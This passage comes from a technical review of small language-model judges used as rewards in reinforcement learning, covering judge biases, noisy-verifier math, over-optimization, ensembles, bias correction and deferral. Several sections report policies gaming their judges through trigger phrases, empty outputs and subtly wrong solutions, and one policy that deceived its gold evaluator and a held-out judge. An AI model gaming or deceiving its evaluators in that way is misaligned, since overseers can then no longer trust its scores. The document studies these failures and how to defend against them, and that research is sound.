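| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −6.4 | +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B, imitation | −0.9 | −1.9 | −4.7 | −2.4 | +1.1 |
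| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | −3.4 | −8.0 | −9.4 | +4.4 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | −2.6 | −5.5 | −10.2 | +5.9 |

Each accuracy comes from 2,500 pairs and has an uncertainty of about ±2 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. The average drop was 3.6 points, but the untrained versions of the same models also dropped by an average of 3.5 points. Much of the drop may therefore come from strong models making mistakes that are harder to spot, rather than from the judges' outdated training data.

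Comparing two judges on the same answers avoids this problem. On answers from stronger models, judges trained on such answers beat judges trained on weaker models' answers by 4.1 points on average. On weaker models' answers, they were only 1.1 points worse. If a judge has to handle both, it makes sense to train it on the stronger models' answers.

Accuracy was lower on new questions in 17 of 18 cases, with an average drop of 4.9 points across all 18. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets of questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. The judges probably remembered something about the correct answers to questions they had trained on. Splitting the data by prompt guards against this. The 24B judge's accuracy dropped the most, perhaps because a larger model can memorise more.

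Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields. The changes were smaller:

- Weak-trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers.
- Strong-trained judges lost 0.4 to 2.0 points on weak answers.
- New questions lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.5 points.
- Training on strong answers improved accuracy on them by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

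They also trained the weak-trained DPO judges for one more epoch on strong answers. In raw accuracy on strong answers, the updated judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind judges trained from scratch, and two of the three had improved by less than a point. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that the update largely removed the advantage of training from scratch. A longer update might work better, since the judges trained from scratch had three epochs.

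### Position, length, style and family

J4R's training made its verdicts more consistent, but swapping the order of the two responses still changed its verdict on nearly a fifth of JudgeBench pairs. These cases are easy to find by judging each pair in both orders, and they can be counted as ties, but this doubles the number of judge calls. Scoring each response separately avoids position bias altogether.

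**Style.** This bias can be very large. RM-Bench compares accuracy when the better answer has the more elaborate style, when the styles match, and when the worse answer is the more elaborate one. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports these results for reward models of the time:

| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
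| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| URM 8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

The 8B Skywork model's accuracy varied by 42 points with style and fell below chance on the hardest pairs. The gap was 25 points for the 340B model, so a larger model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OffsetBias, which used training data designed to counter such biases, had a gap of 34 points.

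RightDiff tries to correct this through the judge's reasoning. The judge first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then writes criteria based only on the material differences and applies them to both responses. During training, a correct verdict receives a higher reward when the listed differences and criteria match a reference list. The 8B judge scored 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat questions, a modest improvement on earlier small models such as OffsetBias, which scored 71.3% in 2024.

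Benchmark scores can hide a judge's length bias. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a baseline that looked only at length scored below chance on every benchmark because the better response was more often the shorter one. A judge that prefers short answers would therefore score higher without judging any better. Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would reveal a preference for either length. Balancing length in the training pairs, as described earlier, addresses the cause of the bias.

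There is less evidence on how much small judges favour their own model family. The small test by DeShong and colleagues, described earlier, found no clear favouritism, but using a judge from a different family than the policy is still a sensible precaution. In the same test, two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, agreed with two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other, by rank correlation on six of seven measures. No expert had graded the answers, so all four judges could share the same mistakes.

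### When the gold evaluator is unreliable

A judge's measured agreement also depends on the quality of the labels it is compared with. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.84 on JudgeBench, where the correct answers are known, but only 0.51 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences. Some of that difference probably comes from people disagreeing with one another. RewardBench 2 labels an answer as factually accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agree, so its factuality score partly measures agreement with those models.

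The problem is greatest for tasks where even the best models judge poorly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ±10 points, so the model may be barely better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

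*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested research judgment by checking whether AI agents choose the same directions that human researchers later pursue. When the directions differed, experts rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers.

If a small judge trained on such a model's labels agrees with the model 90% of the time and their errors are independent, it will match the experts on only 58% of pairs. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, about eight of the model's labels would replace one human label. For this kind of task, a few hundred expert labels, like those used for the conceptual reasoning judge, are probably more useful than a thousand from a model.

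## What happens when a model is trained against a small judge

A fixed test set measures a judge on outputs that stay the same, but during training the policy generates the outputs and shifts towards whatever the judge accepts. The harm from the judge's mistakes therefore depends less on how common they are on the test set than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

### Random errors

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each output. It wrongly accepts a fraction a of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects a fraction b of the good ones, at random. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. A bad output earns a on average and a good one earns 1 − b, so

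expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) r

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, bad outputs receive an average reward of 0.1 and good ones 0.8, a slope of 0.7. Good outputs still receive more, so the policy learns in the right direction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a. If a + b = 1, the slope is zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information. If a + b > 1, the slope is negative and training makes the policy worse.

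*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for real verifiers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, a slope of 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, a slope of 0.50.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes wrong acceptances more harmful on hard prompts. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 as before and large groups, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is 70% of what a perfect judge would give when half of the policy's outputs are good. It falls to 56% when 10% are good and 31% when 2% are good. Swapping the two error rates leaves the slope at 0.7 but lowers the figure for 10% good outputs from 56% to 47%.

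An experiment on code fits this pattern. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python, using 10,239 problems with unit tests, and added random errors to the test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 20.8% of problems after training with clean rewards. With a slope of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors rejected correct code and 14.6% when most accepted incorrect code. It learned nothing with a slope of zero and collapsed with a negative slope.

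Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In another experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the slope is still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of learning and doesn't guarantee that a particular run will be stable.

### Errors the policy can trigger

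The derivation assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts 95% of answers that begin with a certain confident phrase, whether right or wrong. Without the phrase, it accepts 5% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If 5% of the policy's answers start with the phrase, the judge accepts 9.5% of wrong answers and rejects about 19% of right ones. On a fixed test set, this judge looks almost the same as the one with a slope of 0.7.

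The two judges affect the policy very differently. Correcting a wrong answer raises its expected reward from 0.05 to 0.80, while adding the phrase raises it to 0.95 and is much easier to learn. Once every answer starts with the phrase, right and wrong answers both pass 95% of the time. The slope is then zero, so being right no longer increases the policy's expected reward.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in the checker for simple reasoning tasks. With a clean checker, the policy solved 85.6% of the tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any answer starting with "Certainly". The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy used it at the start of training. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only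 half the time.

To exploit a loophole, the policy also has to come across the outputs that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge was built to accept every answer without a box around the final result. The policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such samples. A policy that had not been seeded with the pattern produced only 5 of them in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. A loophole can therefore stay hidden through a whole run and be exploited by a different policy in the next.

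Real judges have such loopholes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. Against another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly to empty outputs.

A small model's own errors can also do more harm than a lot of random noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a coding policy's best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run when the rewards of up to 15% of groups were reversed. But when a 4B model replaced the unit tests as verifier, the best reward levelled off at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30B verifier.

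### Over-optimization

Research on this problem predates GRPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which stood in for human judgment. They then optimized policies against the small models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

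gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

With a weak enough judge, there may be no initial rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5B and 1.5B on GSM8K against untrained judges of 0.6B to 8B. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and its preference for "Yes" over "No" was the reward. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy. Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

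| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's held-out accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

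The Qwen2.5 1.5B judge's slope started at about 0.35 and was at most 0.01 by the end, even assuming the judge accepted every right answer. The 7B judge from the same family resisted much better, but the policy still didn't improve.

Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The judges clearly limited the 1.5B policy, because the same recipe with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so the table is better evidence of the harm judges caused than of the gains they prevented.

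Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A filter for strange text would miss errors like this.

Judges that were larger relative to their policies did not always take longer to fool. The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge, six times its size, 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, about five times its size. How well a judge separated right from wrong answers at the start was a better guide to how badly the policy eventually fooled it (rank correlation −0.69), so it makes sense to compare candidate judges on the policy's own samples before training. The correlation rests on only 12 pairings that share judges and policies, and fine-tuned judges might behave differently.

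### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* is the most detailed test of fine-tuned judges as rewards. The Qwen3 judges described earlier, which ranged from 1.7B to 14B, were trained on about 164,000 examples scored by their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, which was also the gold evaluator. The main judges scored 86 to 89 out of 100 for agreement with the teacher. The team then trained three policies of 4B to 8B for up to 1,200 steps and evaluated them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

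Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended in reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall.

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B judges that had learned to reason by imitating the teacher kept improving according to the gold evaluator, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly. But when the team read more than 100 outputs from one such policy, they found that it consistently got its high scores by deceiving the evaluator instead of doing what the prompts asked. The gold scores of policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge eventually declined.

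The deception also worked on an evaluator that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline, the 8B Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version, trained against a judge that compares pairs, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, compared with 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen policies did not reach this level. The gold evaluator's instructions already called for very low scores on adversarial outputs, and rewriting them to target this particular pattern did not help.

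The experiments also varied how the judge learned:

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Result according to the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the teacher | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned with GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned with GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
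| 8B, imitating short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better policies, but below those from long reasoning |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning, then GRPO (982 tokens) | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement with the teacher on the fixed test set did not predict whether a judge would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to it. The 4B judge that imitated the teacher and the 8B judge trained with GRPO alone agreed with the teacher equally well, but led to opposite results. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B judge, and all the policies still hacked it. Gao and colleagues had also found no measurable benefit from a KL penalty.

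A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate a teacher learns the teacher's errors along with its skill. A policy that exploits these shared errors will then get high scores from the teacher too. Judges trained in other ways make more errors that the teacher doesn't share, so the teacher can detect when a policy exploits them. If this is right, the gold evaluator should not be the model that taught the judge, though the GPT-4.1 result suggests that changing the evaluator may not be enough.

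These results may not carry over to a QLoRA judge on one node. The team appears to have used full fine-tuning throughout, and it trained each policy for about 120 hours on 32 A100s, with another 32 for the reasoning judge. That is about 7,700 GPU-hours, or 40 days on a single machine with eight A100s. Shorter runs might end before the policy learns the deceptive strategy, and a policy trained through an adapter might learn it more slowly. The failures seen with non-reasoning judges appear after less training, so they are probably the more immediate risk on a small machine.

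### Replacing a 32B judge with small encoders

A much smaller judge worked well on narrower questions. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7B policy with LoRA to check claims against a document. The policy splits a claim into sub-questions, answers each one from the document, and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim.

The policy's reward has seven parts. Programs check the format, the number of questions and whether the verdict matches the known label, and an embedding model penalises repeated questions. A 32B judge supplies the other three:

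- **Coverage:** whether the judge can reach the correct verdict from the policy's answers alone.
- **Necessity:** whether removing an answer changes that verdict.
- **Question quality:** whether the document can answer each question, whether the question covers only one point, and whether the answer is faithful to the document.

The team then replaced the 32B judge with a 400M encoder and eight LoRA adapters, one for each narrow task. They trained the adapters on the 32B judge's earlier verdicts, with between 1,200 and 250,000 examples per task. Training all eight took about 24 H100-hours. The paper gives the total size as 3.2B parameters, or eight times 400M, but the adapters share one encoder, so the memory needed should be much closer to that of a single 400M model.

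| | 32B judge | Adapted encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training time | 120 hours on two H100s | 48 hours on one H100 |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Average balanced accuracy, nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| CoverBench (new to the policy) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| LLM-AggreFact (new to the policy) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

The first run took 72 GPU-hours, 70% less than with the large judge, even counting the time spent training the encoders. The accuracy figures come from labelled benchmarks, so the policy could not have raised them by exploiting a model's scoring errors.

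The small loss on the familiar benchmarks is only weak evidence for the encoders. The untrained policy already averaged 83.7%, and training added only 2.6 points, of which the encoders preserved 2.1. Scores on those benchmarks also depend little on the judge, since removing any one of its three rewards lowered them by at most 0.7 points. The two new benchmarks are more informative. Removing one reward lowered scores there by 2.0 to 4.8 points on average, while using the encoders lowered them by only about 1 point. So the encoders seem to have preserved most of the useful signal, although the policy trained with them scored only 0.2 points above the untrained model with step-by-step prompting.

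This result is compatible with the failures above because the setting differed. The policy always received a reward for matching the known label, which limited what it could gain by fooling the encoders. The questions were narrow, and the encoders write no text, so the policy had no reasoning to steer. With one run per judge, the experiment can't separate these factors or measure small differences reliably.

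### Narrower questions

*DecomposeRL* illustrates why the wording of the judge's question matters. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked the judge how relevant each sub-question was to the claim, it scored almost all of them about 0.9, including those that led to a wrong verdict. Checking whether removing a sub-question's answer changed the verdict produced a useful reward. To assess whether a question covered a single point, they also replaced a 0-to-10 rating with a five-item yes-or-no checklist.

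Rubrics can do this for open-ended tasks, but poor ones make a judge worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Their method starts with eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy. It then discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and weights the rest so that related criteria don't count several times. This raised accuracy to 73.3%.

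When used as a reward, these rubrics raised a 4B policy's score by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. The policies also improved on two separate benchmarks, which suggests that the higher training reward didn't come only from hacking. The judges in the accuracy tests were GPT-4o and a 405B model, so it is unclear how much a small judge would gain. The 14B judge that was hacked despite its rubrics gave one overall score. Having the judge answer each rubric item separately and adding up the answers with a program is closer to what worked in *DecomposeRL*.

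### Programmatic checks

Programs can close the simplest loopholes. In the runs that collapsed onto empty outputs, 88% of the outputs the judge wrongly accepted were empty, and one line of code could have rejected them. But the policy may then find another weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer that found which keywords a judge rewarded and wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords. The boilerplate added nothing to the explanations, but it didn't break any rules.

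How the reward combines a program's check with the judge's score also matters. If each contributes up to 1 point and the reward is their sum, a wrong answer that the judge scores 1 earns as much as a right answer that the judge scores 0. If the judge's score counts only when the program accepts the answer, the wrong answer earns nothing, but GRPO gets no signal if every output in a group fails the check.

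The best evidence for combining the two is *DecomposeRL*, where training collapsed without either the format check or the check against known labels. The labels don't have to cover every claim. When only 10% of the claims had labels and the policy's own majority vote replaced some of the missing labels, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 84.6% on the familiar benchmarks and hardly changed on the new ones. That experiment used the 32B judge, so it doesn't show that so few labels are enough with small encoders.

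### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble of adapters on one base model takes little extra memory, but each adapter needs its own pass through the model. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three adapters on a 7B reward model and averaged their scores. Policies trained with the ensemble won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than policies trained with a single reward model. A more cautious score, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation between the adapters, did no better than the average. The adapters worked poorly until the team had fully fine-tuned the shared model to predict rewards, which adds to the memory and compute the method needs.

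Averaging judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, n judges provide about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, three judges provide 1.6. Adapters trained on the same base model and labels probably share more errors than models from different companies do.

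Disagreement between judges may be more useful than their average. Liu and colleagues trained a 4B policy on medical questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges. Averaging the judges' scores gave 0.307 on HealthBench, between the results of training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). When the judges strongly disagreed on an output, the team then replaced its reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group, which made its advantage zero. This affected only about 5% of outputs but raised the result to 0.347. An output that exploits just one judge's weakness would often cause such a disagreement, and the policy would then gain nothing from it.

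The best combination, which used GPT-4o-mini in place of Gemini and gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator, but the ensemble still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers. The results were erratic, though. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no outputs ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored, and 0.330 with 5% ignored. That much variation from small changes in the threshold suggests that differences between training runs could explain much of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant. The judges were also large general models, and it is unclear whether small adapters disagree often enough for the method to work.

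### Refreshing the judge

A judge trained before the run was not trained on the outputs that the policy later learns to write. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. This is indirect evidence for retraining the judge on new outputs during the run, because the comparison did not test a retrained judge. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that one more epoch on newer answers may not be enough.

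The outputs most worth labelling are probably those with the highest judge scores, because successful hacks are concentrated there. A random sample should be labelled too, so that the judge doesn't learn that every high-scoring answer is bad. Labelling 200 outputs at the HealthBench price and retraining an 8B judge would cost less than $40. The main obstacle is getting labels from an evaluator that the policy has not already learned to deceive. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, relabelling with the gold evaluator would have taught the judge to reward the deception.

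### Early stopping

Stopping early works when the policy improves before it starts hacking the judge. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* followed this pattern, so keeping the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have preserved a real gain. Wang's experiments produced almost no gain to preserve, so they would have needed a better judge instead.

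The first sign of hacking is also a poor signal to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was accepting a substantial share of the policy's wrong answers before the policy's accuracy on training problems peaked. However, in the four pairings Wang checked, most of the rise in training accuracy came from the policy sampling its usual answer more consistently, not from solving more problems.

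Gold evaluations have to be frequent when the judge is weak. Wang's policies typically began fooling their judges after 13 to 49 steps, so a run that waits 100 steps for its first gold evaluation could miss that whole period. If the policy also fools the gold evaluator, the gold score never falls, so the stopping rule never triggers. Reading the outputs revealed this failure.

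## Combining a small judge with full-scale evaluation

A policy can learn to exploit a small judge. Labels from the gold evaluator (*gold labels*) usually reveal this, but labelling every output this way is too expensive. Instead, a random sample of gold labels can correct the small judge's average score, the small judge can pass difficult cases to a stronger one, or a stronger model can use the small judge as a tool.

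### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the goal is to estimate how often a policy's outputs are good. The small judge scores a large set of outputs. The gold evaluator labels a separate random sample, which the small judge scores too. The corrected estimate is

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (gold − judge) on the sample

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it, whatever caused it. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*.

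For example, suppose half the outputs are good and the judge gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, equally often for good and bad outputs. It scores 10,000 outputs, and another 200 have gold labels. With the gold labels alone, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035. The difference between gold and judge is zero for 85% of outputs, so its variance is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the gold labels. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard error of √(0.25/10,000 + 0.15/200) = 0.028. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 320 gold labels, or 1.6 times as many.

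The plain correction relies too heavily on a judge that makes this many mistakes. A better version gives its verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = gold average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ in this example is 0.69, which lowers the standard error to 0.025 and makes each gold label as informative as 1.92 labels without the judge. With unlimited judged outputs, that figure rises to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Here ρ is 0.7, so the limit is 1.96.

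The same judge becomes less useful as the policy improves. The table assumes that the judge's error rate stays at 15% and that it scores an unlimited number of outputs.

| Share of outputs that are good | Value of one gold label, plain correction | Value of one gold label, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 1.81 |
| 85% | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 1.18 |

A value below 1 means the estimate would be more precise without the judge. The weighted version avoids this, and λ can be estimated from the labelled sample, so there is little reason to use the plain version.

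### The limit on savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the gold labels. The theorem covers pass/fail verdicts, a random sample of gold labels, and any method that gives an unbiased estimate. It assumes that the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so each gold label is worth at most two labels used without a judge, however many outputs the judge scores.

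The 50% example above does not meet this condition, because the judge is right 85% of the time and the policy 50%. Its limit of 1.96 is close to 2 by coincidence. The condition holds in the table's last two rows, where the values are well below 2. Dorner and colleagues also derived a looser bound for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, each label is worth at most 2/ε. In the 50% example, ε is 0.3 and the bound is 6.7, but the limit is still 1.96, so a judge much more accurate than the policy does not guarantee a large saving.

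In practice, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a label was worth more than 2 only when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of its verdict helped in every case. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, a label was worth slightly more than 2 even for Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate than the judge. If a judge returns an expected rating, the correction should likewise use the full rating instead of rounding it to pass or fail.

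A fine-tuned judge can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train it. If half the outputs are good and the judge is wrong on 5% of all outputs, each human label is worth up to 5.3 labels used without the judge. But many judges are far less accurate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were evenly balanced, each human label would be worth 1.16 labels used without the judge.

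### Why old labels cannot correct a new policy

Another correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, uses the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a fraction q₁ of good outputs, rejects a fraction q₀ of bad ones, and accepts a fraction p overall, then

estimate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is the slope from the previous section, which measures how much more often the judge accepts good outputs than bad ones. Dividing by a small slope magnifies every error in the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that for large samples this method is less precise than even the plain correction. In the example with 200 gold labels, its standard error is 0.037, slightly higher than with the gold labels alone.

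This formula lets someone measure q₀ and q₁ once and reuse them for every model, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the slopes were similar on mathematics questions, at 0.64 and 0.67, but differed on biology questions, at 0.18 and 0.53. Reusing one model's error rates for the other can reverse a comparison, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected estimate ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

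The same problem arises within a training run, because the policy at step 200 differs from the one at step 0, so every checkpoint needs its own gold labels. Suppose the judge from the example starts with no overall bias, so the correction is zero. The policy still writes good outputs half the time, but it learns to write bad ones that the judge accepts 60% of the time instead of 15%. The judge's average rises from 50% to 72.5% with no real improvement. The old labels would still give a correction of zero, so new ones are needed to detect the 22.5-point bias.

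### Deferring uncertain cases

A correction makes the average score more accurate but doesn't show which scores are wrong, and training needs a score for every output. Deferral is meant to improve individual scores. The small judge scores the cases where it is confident, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the small judge scores, and *risk* is the share of those it gets wrong. Raising the required confidence usually lowers both.

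Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that risk stays below a target. Using 500 human-labelled examples, they started with a very strict threshold and relaxed it step by step. At each step they counted the judge's mistakes and computed an upper bound on its true risk. They kept the last threshold before the bound exceeded the target.

For example, suppose the target risk is 10% and the bound has 90% confidence. At one threshold, the judge handles 200 of the 500 examples and gets 12 wrong, so the observed risk is 6% and the bound is about 9%. At the next, looser threshold, it handles 300 and gets 26 wrong. The observed risk of 8.7% is still below the target, but the bound is about 11%, so the stricter threshold is used and coverage is 40%.

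The bound matters in practice. When Jung and colleagues applied the method to summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by observed risk alone met it in only 47.5%. The cascade gave a verdict in only 55.7% of cases and left the rest to people. More than half of its verdicts came from the two cheaper models.

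Deferral also needs a confidence measure that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Mistral 7B's probabilities did slightly worse than chance at this on a set of chatbot comparisons. Jung and colleagues got better results by running the judge five times, each time with five examples labelled by a different person, and averaging its probabilities. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 61.8% to 68.4% and cut the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 7.5. These judges were only prompted, so a fine-tuned judge's probabilities might be more reliable.

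Very small judges may contribute little at a strict risk target. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), 8B and 14B judges each covered more than 80% of an 8B model's answers to two sets of difficult factual questions at a risk of 20%, while a 4B judge covered less than 15%. When a 70B model wrote the answers, the best judge covered only 53% on one of the sets. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) found that a 1.7B classifier met its risk target on only 3 of 15 splits.

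Requiring several judges to agree is another way to decide when to defer, but one weak judge can cause far more deferrals. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), three strong judges settled 89.7% of cases without human review. Adding a weak fourth judge cut this to 29% and barely improved the verdicts.

### Deferral during training

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used deferral during reinforcement learning. The small judge, an 8B model trained on 6,766 pairs, compared two responses without writing any reasoning. An extra output layer measured how far each new pair was from the training data, and pairs beyond a threshold distance went to DeepSeek-R1.

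They used this distance because a judge can be uncertain for two reasons. If two responses are almost equally good, a stronger judge will help little. If the pair is unlike anything in the small judge's training data, a stronger judge may be more accurate. They also argue that this kind of uncertainty is hard to define for a scalar reward model, because its scores have no fixed zero point.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Benchmark | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
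|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | RewardBench | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 24% | RewardBench | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 100% | RewardBench | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 0% | RM-Bench | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 44% | RM-Bench | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | RM-Bench | 88.1% | 88.1% |

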